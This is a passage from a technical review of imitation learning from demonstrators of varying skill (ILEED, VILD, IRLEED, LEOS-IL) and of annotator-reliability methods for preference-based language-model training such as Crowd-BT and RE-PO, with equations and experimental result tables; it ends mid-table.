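Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that ILEED's model of error is simple. It assigns each demonstrator one number per state and treats every mistake as noise around the optimal policy. They also acknowledge that the method depends on good state vectors, which are hard to learn when demonstrators explore only part of the environment. They had not yet checked whether the estimates are accurate when expertise varies by state. A follow-up by Beliaev and Pedarsani adds a bias in the reward each demonstrator pursues, which is needed to model a driver like Cleo.

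The Square operators violate the noise assumption. The Worse operators are slower, and Guo and colleagues found that pauses explain little of the difference, since removing the steps where the gripper was almost still only lowered the ratio of Worse to Better recording lengths from 1.93 to 1.81. A slow operator therefore makes smaller movements throughout the task. This shifts the center of their actions, but ILEED gives all operators the same centers and can only represent the shift as extra variance. It may then rate slow operators as less skilled, which agrees with the tier labels, even though it models their actions incorrectly.

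Pan and colleagues tested ILEED on data with a different kind of error, in which mistakes are consistent rather than random. Six simulated demonstrators each supplied 5,000 state-action pairs, some from a fully trained policy and the rest from an early version of it that made these consistent mistakes. The share of optimal pairs ranged across demonstrators from 10% to 90% in one test and from 5% to 15% in the other. They ran ILEED and cloning ten times per seed and kept the run with the highest likelihood.

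ILEED performed similarly to cloning. On the ant task with the wide range of expertise, ILEED scored 1,428 and cloning scored 1,342. The early policy scored 1,266 and the fully trained one 6,766. ILEED had the higher average in five of the eight settings, which covered four tasks and both tests, and cloning had the higher average in three. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ILEED did clearly worse in the wide-range test, scoring 1,526 to cloning's 2,318.

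Another difficulty, besides the consistent errors, is that ILEED models which action a demonstrator takes in a given state, but not which states they visit. A fully trained ant and a stumbling one are mostly in different states. In a state that only the good policy reaches, all six demonstrators take good actions, and in a state that only the early policy reaches, all six take the same bad ones. They therefore behave almost identically in any given state, so ILEED has almost no differences from which to estimate their skill. Human demonstrators of unequal skill would also visit different states, though probably with more overlap than in this test.

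Choosing when to stop training also mattered. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, ILEED's best saved policy in the wide-range test scored 345, about as high as the fully trained policy, but its last five saved policies averaged 17. Cloning fell similarly, from 329 to 21. Finding the best saved policy requires the true reward, and the likelihood that ILEED uses to choose between runs did not prevent the drop.

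Pan and colleagues' own method, LEOS-IL, does use the states. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator supplied each state-action pair. If demonstrator $i$ supplied a share $\mu_i$ of the data and a fraction $\alpha_i$ of their pairs are optimal, then

$$P(i \mid \text{optimal pair}) \propto \mu_i\,\alpha_i.$$

If two demonstrators with expertise $\alpha_1 = 0.9$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$ contribute equal amounts of data, an optimal pair comes from the first with probability 0.9. The method works backward from the classifier's predictions to a score for each pair, re-estimates $\alpha_i$ as the fraction of demonstrator $i$'s pairs that score above one half, and repeats.

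In the wide-range test, the estimated fractions were within 0.004 of the true ones. In the low-expertise test, the estimates were in the right order but too high. On the ant, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.25, while the true fractions ranged from 0.05 to 0.15. The resulting policies scored 6,085 on the ant in the wide-range test and 5,932 in the low-expertise test.

Part of this advantage over ILEED comes from practice in the environment, which ILEED doesn't use. LEOS-IL also had the benefit of useful information, because Pan and colleagues set the share of pairs that it treats as optimal to the true average. In the low-expertise test on the ant, halving that share made almost no difference, but doubling it from 10% to 20% reduced the score from 5,932 to 1,757. Somebody with an unlabeled dataset would have to guess the share, and guessing too high would lose most of the benefit.

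## Estimating expertise together with a reward function

ILEED estimates skill while copying actions. VILD, IRLEED and LEOS-IL instead learn a function that scores state-action pairs, then look for a policy that gets high scores.

One reason to take the extra step of learning a reward is that errors compound in cloning. If a cloned policy makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, 87% of its attempts at a 200-step task contain at least one. A policy that practices with a learned reward visits, during training, the states that follow such mistakes and can learn to recover, if the reward is still accurate there.

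The other reason is that a reward function can represent a consistent preference, such as Cleo's for coasting, but random noise around the best action can't. VILD deals only with compounding error, while IRLEED and LEOS-IL also try to handle wrong aims.

### VILD: intended and executed actions

In VILD, all demonstrators want to do the right thing, but some execute it badly. At each step, demonstrator $k$ chooses an intended action $a_t$ from the optimal policy and then executes a noisy version of it, $u_t$:

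$$a_t \sim \pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t), \qquad u_t \sim \mathcal{N}(a_t,\, C_k).$$

The environment responds to $u_t$, and the recordings contain only $u_t$. The variances in $C_k$ measure the demonstrator's lack of skill. Each action dimension has its own variance, so an operator can be steady with one joint of a robot and shaky with another. However, the variances are the same in every state.

Fitting the policy and the variances directly would be a form of cloning. In *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, the published version of the work, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020) instead estimate the demonstrators' quality together with a reward $r$, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The probability of a recorded trajectory is proportional to

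$$\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,u_t)\int \exp\big(r(s_t,a)\big)\,\mathcal{N}(u_t;\,a,\,C_k)\,da,$$

where the integral covers every action that the demonstrator might have intended.

#### How VILD estimates the reward and the noise

Turning this into a probability requires a sum over all possible trajectories, which is infeasible in large environments. VILD uses variational estimation, which replaces a difficult integral with a simpler distribution and trains that distribution to make the approximation as close as possible. One of its two distributions is the learner's policy. The other guesses the intended action behind each executed one. For an action with one dimension and noise variance $c_k$, the best guess is

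$$q(a\mid s,u,k)\propto \exp\!\left(r(s,a)-\frac{(u-a)^2}{2c_k}\right).$$

Suppose that the reward for steering at angle $a$ is $-a^2/2$, so the best angle is zero, and a driver steers at 2 degrees. If the driver's variance is 0.1, VILD's guess of the intended action is centered on 1.82 degrees. If the variance is 4, it is centered on 0.4 degrees. ILEED would give the unskilled driver's action less weight, but VILD also corrects the action before learning from it. The correction relies on the current reward, so a wrong reward moves unskilled drivers' actions to the wrong angles. Training starts with guesses close to the executed actions, as if everyone had done what they intended.

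Each round of training has five steps:

1. Let the current policy act and record what it does.
2. Improve the guesses about the demonstrators' intended actions.
3. Update each demonstrator's variance.
4. Raise the reward of the guessed actions and lower the reward of the learner's own actions.
5. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the new reward.

The original objective penalizes large variances too weakly, so Tangkaratt and colleagues add a penalty. With this penalty, the best value of $c_k$ is almost exactly the average squared distance between the executed actions and the guessed intended actions. Raykar and colleagues estimate the error of annotators who give numerical answers in the same way, but use estimated true values instead of guessed intended actions.

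VILD also uses the variances to choose whose recordings to learn from when it updates the reward, sampling demonstrators in proportion to their total inverse variance. Ordinary importance sampling would then restore each demonstrator's original influence by giving smaller weights to those sampled more often and larger weights to the rest. But VILD caps the weights at 1, so demonstrators it rarely samples don't regain their original influence.

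The main experiments used ten simulated demonstrators with noise levels (standard deviations) from 0.01 to 1. If VILD estimated these levels perfectly, the least noisy demonstrator would supply 95% of the samples and, after the capped weights were applied, have about 66% of the total influence. The three least noisy demonstrators would together have 98%.

#### Results on simulated control tasks

The table shows average returns when the noise follows VILD's model. The column for other methods gives the highest score among five adversarial and inverse reinforcement learning methods, none of which estimates expertise.

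| Task | Best demonstrator | Average demonstrator | Best other method | VILD, no reweighting | VILD, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,311 | 1,546 | 1,244 | 1,848 | 4,559 |
| Ant | 3,985 | 1,033 | 1,417 | 1,426 | 3,719 |
| Walker2d | 4,651 | 1,904 | 1,795 | 2,132 | 3,470 |
| Humanoid | 5,220 | 2,946 | 4,274 | 4,840 | 3,781 |

With reweighting, VILD outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on the first three tasks and slightly exceeded the best demonstrator on HalfCheetah. GAIL scored below the average demonstrator on all four tasks, which supports the suspicion that unweighted methods do worse than the average demonstrator in practice.

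Most of VILD's gain on HalfCheetah and Ant comes from the reweighting. Without it, VILD scores only a few hundred points above the average demonstrator on the first three tasks. The skill estimates therefore seem to help mainly by picking out the few best demonstrators. Tangkaratt and colleagues don't test a simpler method that ranks the demonstrators and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the top three, so it isn't clear how much the correction of intended actions adds.

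Humanoid is the exception. Reweighting reduced VILD's score there, perhaps because noise is a poor measure of skill on that task. Reweighting concentrates on the steadiest demonstrator, who earned 4,315, but the demonstrator with a noise level of 0.4 earned 5,220. Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest instead that reweighting biases the updates. The reweighted score also varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 557.

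In other tests, the noise grew over time and with the size of the action, as it does in human movement. VILD's model doesn't account for this, but its HalfCheetah score with reweighting fell only from 4,559 to 4,394, while its score without reweighting fell from 1,848 to 1,159. A rough ranking of the demonstrators is probably enough for choosing whom to sample, even when the noise model is wrong.

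VILD ranked the demonstrators accurately under the simpler noise, and its estimates of their noise levels were close to the true ones except for the least skilled demonstrators. Tangkaratt and colleagues also tested the cloning version, which uses the same noise model but doesn't learn a reward or practice in the environment. It handled poor demonstrations fairly well but did worse than VILD overall, which they attribute to compounding error.

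### IRLEED: a biased reward and a precision

VILD assumes that every demonstrator intends the optimal action. IRLEED (Beliaev and Pedarsani, AAAI 2025; preprint 2024) instead gives each demonstrator $i$ a reward bias $\epsilon_i$ and a precision $\beta_i$.

In its basic form, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top f(s,a)$, such as progress along the road and speed at a junction. Demonstrator $i$ perceives the weights as $\theta+\epsilon_i$ and acts according to

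$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto\exp\!\big(\beta_i\,Q^{\text{soft}}_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q^{\text{soft}}$ includes the value of what happens later. A driver who overrates arriving early therefore plans a whole trip around that mistake. IRLEED looks for the $\theta$, $\epsilon_i$ and $\beta_i$ that make the recorded trajectories most likely.

#### What the three gradients do

Let $\tilde f_i$ be the average feature counts in demonstrator $i$'s recordings, and $\bar f_i$ the counts that the current model predicts for that person. Writing $L$ for the log-likelihood, the gradients are

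$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_i\beta_i(\tilde f_i-\bar f_i),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\epsilon_i}=\beta_i(\tilde f_i-\bar f_i),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}=(\theta+\epsilon_i)^\top(\tilde f_i-\bar f_i).$$

Suppose the model predicts that Ana brakes at 70% of junctions, but she brakes at 90%. This gap of 0.2 raises the value of braking in both the shared reward $\theta$ and Ana's bias. The shared reward depends on everyone's gaps, with more weight on demonstrators with higher precision, while Ana's bias responds only to her own data.

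The gradient for the precision compares the reward Ana earns with the reward the model predicts, both measured as she perceives it. Her precision rises if she earns more than predicted, because she is pursuing her aim more consistently than her current precision implies, and falls if she earns less. A very consistent Cleo would therefore strongly influence the shared reward.

The likelihood depends on $\theta$ and $\epsilon_i$ only through their sum, so different ways of dividing the reward fit equally well. How the training proceeds then affects the result. If every precision stays at 1, all the weights start at zero and gradient ascent uses equal steps, the shared reward ends up as

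$$\theta=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the reward that best explains demonstrator $i$ alone. This is close to a plain average, so biases in different directions tend to cancel.

With one Ana and two Cleos, the biases don't cancel. Ana's recordings imply that braking is worth 2.2 more than coasting, and each Cleo's imply that it is worth 2.2 less. The formula gives a shared reward that favors coasting by 0.55, which is about what standard inverse reinforcement learning gives on the pooled data. In their gridworld experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani fit the shared reward first and update the biases and precisions afterward, so they start from the standard method's result.

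#### Gridworlds

Their first experiment compares IRLEED with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in a small gridworld. They tested 121 combinations of average accuracy and precision, with 100 random repetitions of each. For each combination, they created five demonstrators, each with a random bias and precision, and collected 40 trajectories per demonstrator.

Across the 121 settings, IRLEED improved on the standard method by 30.3%. The improvement was larger when the demonstrators were less accurate or more precise, which is when modeling the bias should help most.

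These conditions were favorable, though. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases independently from a bell curve centered on zero, so different demonstrators' errors tended to cancel. People who learn from the same instructor or use the same awkward controller may share a bias, and the experiment doesn't test this case.

#### Lunar Lander

For harder tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani added the biases and precisions to IQ-Learn, a method that represents the reward and the policy with a single $Q$ function. IQ-Learn can train with or without access to the environment, so IRLEED can too. Having both options makes it possible to separate the effect of modeling the demonstrators from that of training in the environment.

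In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land safely. The table gives average returns over 30 runs, as multiples of the best demonstrator's return. Each dataset came from three demonstrators.

| Precision, accuracy | Average demonstrator | ILEED, offline | IQ-Learn, offline | IRLEED, offline | IRLEED, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Low, high | 0.54 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
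| High, low | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| High, high | 0.86 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all three settings with flawed data. ILEED did so only when the demonstrators had no reward bias, as we would expect from a method that models errors as noise. On clean data, the methods perform about equally.

Practice in the environment made surprisingly little difference. IRLEED did slightly better without it in two of the three flawed settings, so most of its advantage over plain IQ-Learn must come from modeling the demonstrators. But IRLEED did not fully make up for the flaws in the data. In the low-precision, low-accuracy setting, the best demonstrator's return was only 171, so IRLEED's ratio of 1.34 means a return of about 229, compared with about 271 when it learned from clean data.

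The difference between methods was smaller on Cartpole, a simple balancing task. With low precision and low accuracy, offline IRLEED's return was 1.56 times the best demonstrator's, and ILEED's was 1.38 times. In the other settings, both methods' returns were close to the best demonstrator's.

#### Atari games with human recordings

The last experiment combines recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players on two Atari games and trains all methods offline. IRLEED treats each collection as coming from a single demonstrator. The table shows average scores over five runs.

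| Game and data | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders: program only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders: human only | 110 | 179 | 123 |
| Space Invaders: both | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert: program only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert: human only | 0 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Qbert: both | 5,511 | 8,248 | 9,336 |

Adding the human recordings, which were nearly useless on their own, raised IRLEED's score by 18% on Space Invaders and 16% on Qbert. The other methods' scores changed much less.

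However, this is weak evidence about human skill. The human data was recorded from screenshots of web browsers, and its colors and timing differed slightly from those of the environment used to test the policies. Beliaev and Pedarsani attribute the poor results with human data alone to this mismatch. IRLEED may therefore have learned to compensate for the recording format, which is useful but different from recognizing a weak player. The experiment also treated all the human players as one demonstrator, so it couldn't compare them with each other.

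### LEOS-IL: a mixture of good and bad behavior

LEOS-IL doesn't model how actions go wrong. Pan and colleagues assume that there are only two kinds of behavior in the data, optimal and suboptimal, and that demonstrators differ only in how much of each they supply:

$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho^*(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a).$$

Here $\rho^*$ and $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ are how often each kind of behavior produces a state-action pair, and $\alpha_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s expertise. The model doesn't require the suboptimal behavior to be random, so it can be as consistent as Cleo's coasting, but it has to be the same for every demonstrator. If Ben makes random mistakes and Cleo has the wrong aim, the model needs more than two components.

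The formula describes demonstrators who record some good trajectories and some bad ones better than it describes those who switch between good and bad behavior within a trajectory, because switching can lead to states that neither behavior would reach alone. The Can-Paired dataset fits the formula well, but LEOS-IL couldn't separate the dataset's good trajectories from its bad ones, because the method needs at least two demonstrators with different shares of good behavior.

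#### Recovering the score from identities

Let $x(s,a)$ be the probability that a pair is optimal if optimal and suboptimal pairs were equally common. When demonstrator $i$ supplied a fraction $\mu_i$ of the data, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a pair came from that person:

$$P(i\mid s,a)=\frac{\mu_i\,[\alpha_i x+(1-\alpha_i)(1-x)]}{\sum_j\mu_j\,[\alpha_j x+(1-\alpha_j)(1-x)]}.$$

A neural network outputs $x$, and this formula turns it into a guess about who supplied the pair. The dataset records who supplied each pair, so ordinary supervised learning can train the network without quality labels. The shares $\alpha_i$ start at random values, and LEOS-IL re-estimates them from the scores as it trains the network.

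Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data and have expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1. A suboptimal pair comes from the better demonstrator with probability 0.10. The boundary for counting a pair as optimal is a score of one half, where this probability is 0.50. The classifier would therefore have to overestimate the probability by at least 0.40 to count a suboptimal pair as optimal.

When demonstrators are almost equally poor, who supplied a pair is only weak evidence of its quality. With expertise levels of 0.15 and 0.05, for example, a suboptimal pair comes from the better demonstrator with probability 0.47. The boundary is at 0.50, so an error of three percentage points is enough to make a suboptimal pair look optimal.

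In the experiments, LEOS-IL also identified optimal pairs less reliably when the demonstrators' expertise levels were closer together. With six demonstrators whose levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, at least 99.8% of the pairs it marked as optimal were optimal on all four tasks. When the levels ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, this fell to between 43% and 79%. On HalfCheetah, the narrower range also required an average of nearly ten random starts before the estimated levels were far enough apart, compared with one for the wider range.

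The calculation of $x$ also assumes equal amounts of optimal and suboptimal data, and this assumption matters more when expertise is low. On the ant task with the wide range, LEOS-IL labeled about 99.9% of pairs correctly for any assumed optimal share from 0.3 to 0.8. With the low range, it rejected every pair when the assumed share was 0.4 or less, and its accuracy fell to 20% when the assumed share was 0.6.

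#### Using the score as a reward

The score is reliable only near the recorded data, and a new policy soon goes elsewhere. LEOS-IL therefore keeps training the score while the policy practices. Each round works as follows:

1. The policy acts and adds its own state-action pairs.
2. The score network trains on three losses. One is the original task of guessing identities. Another penalizes high scores for the learner's own pairs. The third blends a learner's pair with one that LEOS-IL believes to be optimal, and asks for a score equal to the optimal pair's share of the blend.
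3. LEOS-IL ranks the recorded pairs again and keeps the top fraction $k$ as its new set of optimal examples.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, using the reward $-\log(1-x)$.

The reward is 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 4.61 at 0.99, so it strongly favors pairs that look certain to be optimal. This can encourage the policy to stay among a few high-scoring pairs without finishing the task. Pan and colleagues prove that maximizing the reward gives the optimal policy under a condition that rules out this behavior. The condition is very strong, because if all optimal pairs had the same score, it would hold only if no policy except the optimal one could stay entirely within those pairs.

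Penalizing the learner's own pairs makes sense early in training, when the learner is poor, but once the learner improves, it trains the network to treat good behavior as bad. LEOS-IL therefore stops updating its set of optimal examples once the set becomes stable. Without this rule, the return on the ant task fell from 6,085 to 2,130 in the wide-range test and from 5,932 to 1,018 in the low-expertise test.

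#### Results for wide and low expertise

The table compares LEOS-IL with the best-scoring competing method on each task and with GAIL trained only on the optimal pairs, a baseline that requires perfect labels. The competing methods include ILEED, WGAIL and plain behavioral cloning. Each result is the average over the last five saved policies and five random seeds.

| Task | Expertise range | Best rival | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal pairs only | Original optimal policy |
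|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 | 6,766 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 | 15,948 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 116 | 305 | 294 | 340 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 49 | 195 | 244 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 | 5,639 |
| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 | 5,639 |

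LEOS-IL scores far above the competing methods in both tests. It does about as well as GAIL with perfect labels when the demonstrators' expertise varies widely, but falls behind it on every task except the ant when expertise is low. HalfCheetah is hard even with perfect labels, so much of the remaining gap there comes from the difficulty of imitation rather than from estimating quality.

Practice corrected most of the mistakes in the low-expertise labels. The share of pairs marked optimal that really were optimal rose from 52% to 98% on the ant task and from 43% to 92% on Walker2d. Keeping the original labels throughout reduced the ant's return from 5,932 to 3,316.

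However, because $k$ equaled the true share of optimal pairs, relabeling always marked the right number of pairs as optimal, while the original labels on the ant task marked almost twice that number. Keeping only the top 10% under the original scores might have removed many of the same mistakes without any practice, but the paper doesn't test this.

#### Fewer demonstrators

Pan and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrators on the ant task from two to eight. In the wide-range test, the average error in the estimated expertise levels stayed below 0.001 throughout. The low-expertise results were less regular:

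| Demonstrators | Average error in estimated expertise | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.140 | 6,051 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 5,637 |
| 6 | 0.097 | 5,932 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 6,147 |

The estimates were worst with two demonstrators and best with eight, but the error was smaller with four than with six. With two, LEOS-IL estimated levels of 0.19 and 0.29 when the true levels were 0.05 and 0.15. The policy learned from two demonstrators was still almost as good as the one learned from eight, probably because relabeling with the correct share makes up for poor initial estimates.

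Each demonstrator supplied 5,000 pairs, so tests with fewer demonstrators also had less data. Two demonstrators were enough in these tests, but all the suboptimal pairs came from one saved policy, which matches the model's assumption. Real demonstrators make different kinds of mistakes, so a larger group might matter more for them.

### How the three models differ

| | VILD | IRLEED | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
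| What all demonstrators share | The intended behavior | The true reward | One optimal and one suboptimal behavior |
| What differs between them | The amount of noise | A reward bias and a precision | The share of optimal behavior |
| Consistent errors | Not modeled | Different for each person | The same for everyone |
| Access to the environment | Required | Optional | Required for the policy, but not for the first estimates |

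Demonstrations from Robomimic's slower operators would be a useful test, because these operators make smaller movements throughout the task. VILD would have to model the difference as noise around a faster intended movement. IRLEED could model it as a personal preference for moving slowly, which seems closest to the truth. LEOS-IL could treat slow movement as the suboptimal behavior, but only if the slow operators all moved in much the same way.

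VILD and LEOS-IL are also hard to use on a real robot because a half-trained policy must practice many times, which takes time and can damage the robot. LEOS-IL's first stage needs only the recordings, so engineers could use its scores to weight the data when cloning a policy, but they would lose the corrections that come from practice. IRLEED can run entirely offline.

The published results can't show which method is best. None of the three papers compares its method with either of the other two, and each tests mainly on simulated demonstrators who make the kind of error its own model describes.

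## Annotator reliability in preference data

Language models are also trained on data from people of unequal skill. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on answers people wrote, which is behavioral cloning. Good answers are expensive to write, so developers then show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The methods that estimate an annotator's reliability from these comparisons share much of their mathematics with ILEED.

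### From comparisons to a policy

The usual model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors in sports. If $r(x,y)$ is the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

This is the Boltzmann choice model with two options and a precision of 1.

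*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes two ways to train on these data. The older one first fits a reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs a single score, by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the expected reward, with a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model.

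Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ and subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels $Z(x)$, which leaves

$$\Delta = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

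DPO puts the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ over the recorded preferences.

Both routes use the same formula for every annotator. Suppose Ana and Ben are now annotators, and Ana picks the better answer 90% of the time while Ben guesses. If they label the same pairs, the better answer wins 70% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.85, whereas Ana's choices alone would give 2.2. The better answer still ranks higher, but if Ben labels most of the coding prompts and Ana most of the medical ones, the model will learn that good and bad code are nearly equal in quality.

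### Crowd-BT: the probability of a flipped preference

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought the reliability parameter of the labeling models to comparisons. They wanted to rank items such as documents or images from the judgments of paid online workers. In their model, Crowd-BT, annotator $k$ reports the true preference with probability $\eta_k$ and the opposite otherwise:

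$$P(i \succ_k j) = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j - s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of item $i$. As in the labeling models, someone who clicks at random ($\eta_k = 0.5$) has no influence, and the model reverses the answers of someone who is always wrong ($\eta_k = 0$).

With two options, this is the same mixture as ILEED's, with an expertise level of $\rho = 2\eta - 1$. The only difference is that $\eta$ can fall below one half, which would require a negative $\rho$, and ILEED restricts $\rho$ to be at least zero.

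Reversing every score and replacing each $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ leaves the likelihood unchanged. To choose between these two solutions, Chen and colleagues set every $\eta_k$ to 1, fit the scores, and only then start adjusting the reliabilities. They recommend this as long as the average annotator is better than random. Otherwise, they suggest measuring each annotator on a few pairs with known answers.

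A separate problem arises when one group of items wins every comparison against another, because the likelihood then keeps rising as the gap between their scores grows. To prevent this, Crowd-BT adds an imaginary item that beats every real item once and loses to each once, as judged by a perfect annotator.

Chen and colleagues' method also chooses which annotator should label which pair next. They report that this reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the total labeling cost. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), the plain Bradley-Terry model performs badly on crowdsourced data, where workers' reliability varies.

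### A precision for each rater

The other way to describe a rater is to put a precision inside the choice model:

$$P(i \succ_k j) = \sigma\big(\beta_k\,(s_i - s_j)\big).$$

The two descriptions differ most on easy comparisons. A rater with $\eta = 0.9$ and a rater with $\beta = 0.78$ both pick the better item 68% of the time when the gap is 1. When the gap is 5, the second rater is right 98% of the time, but the first is right only 89% of the time. A flip probability therefore suits misclicks and inattention, while a precision suits raters who find close calls hard.

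In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) use each rater's precision to decide whom to ask, and find that the less precise rater is often more informative. If one answer is only slightly better, a perfect rater still always picks it, so the learner finds out which answer is better but not by how much. A less precise rater sometimes picks the other answer, which shows the learner that the gap is small.

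A very precise rater can provide much less information than a noisier one. The information one comparison provides about the gap $\Delta$ is proportional to $\beta^2\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,[1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)]$, where $\beta$ is the rater's precision. For a gap of 1, this peaks at a precision of about 2.4, and a rater with a precision of 10 provides only about 1% as much information as one at the peak. In Crowd-BT, by contrast, a more reliable annotator is always more informative for reliabilities above one half.

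However, Barnett and colleagues assume that each rater's precision is known in advance. We can infer the size of a gap from a rater's mistakes only if we know how error-prone the rater is. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares methods that estimate the precisions and the scores together.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treats mistakes as deliberate choices. It also finds that a fitted $\beta$ can approximate many systematic biases well enough to improve reward learning. Fitting $\beta$ doesn't help with a rater like Cleo, who mostly prefers the worse option, because her best-fitting nonnegative $\beta$ is zero.

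A single precision value per rater is also crude. Liu and colleagues describe later work in which precision varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background, much as expertise varies with the state in ILEED.

### RE-PO: weighting each label during training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds Crowd-BT's annotator model into language-model training, replacing the item scores with the policy. For each recorded preference, a hidden variable indicates whether the label matches the one an error-free annotator would have given.

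Let $p_i$ be the probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded preference, and $k$ the annotator who recorded it. The E-step computes the probability that the label is correct:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

If the policy gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.2, an annotator reliability of 0.6 produces a weight of 0.27. With a reliability of 0.95, the weight is 0.83 because the annotator's reliability outweighs the low probability the policy assigns.

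The M-step trains the policy on both orderings, with weight $w_i$ on the recorded one and $1-w_i$ on its reverse. It also sets each annotator's reliability to the average weight of their labels. In practice, RE-PO updates the reliabilities after every small batch, with a moving average:

$$\eta_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\eta_k + \alpha\,\bar w_k,$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the average weight of the annotator's labels in that batch and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

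#### How hard each label pushes

Differentiating the loss with respect to the gap $\Delta$ shows how strongly a label pushes the policy toward the recorded preference. This push is $1-p$ for DPO and $w-p$ for RE-PO.

| Policy's probability for the recorded preference | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| RE-PO, reliability 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| RE-PO, reliability 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

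DPO gives the most weight to the labels that the policy assigns the lowest probability, which include most of the mislabeled ones. RE-PO gives a label almost no weight once the policy assigns a very high probability to its being wrong.

When the reliability is above one half, $w$ is always greater than $p$, so each update still moves toward the recorded label, only more weakly. Cao and colleagues write that a low weight reverses the direction of training, toward the true preference, which isn't quite right in this case.

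In one low-weight example, the prompt asks for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The preferred answer gives the right number, then adds a long series of invented problems and solutions. The rejected answer gives the same number and one line of explanation. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037.

#### The recovery theorem

Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates to a rater's estimated reliability converge to the true value from any starting point between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences. The second assumption removes the main difficulty, because a rater's reliability is easy to estimate when the true preferences are known.

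To test the theorem, they treated GPT-4o's choices as the truth, added controlled noise to copies of a preference dataset, and trained a model with half a billion parameters. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, and making one annotator noisier did not disturb the estimate for the other.

They also acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high weights to wrong labels. All their main experiments start from instruction-tuned models that already have reasonable preferences. The starting model thus plays the same role as Crowd-BT's assumption that annotators are mostly good, because it determines which of the two mirror-image solutions training reaches.

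#### Results

The main experiments add RE-PO to DPO and three related losses (IPO, SimPO and CPO), using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges each answer against a reference answer. The win rates are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Label smoothing is a simple alternative that treats every label as slightly less certain.

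| Loss | Mistral: standard | Mistral: smoothed | Mistral: RE-PO | Llama: standard | Llama: smoothed | Llama: RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
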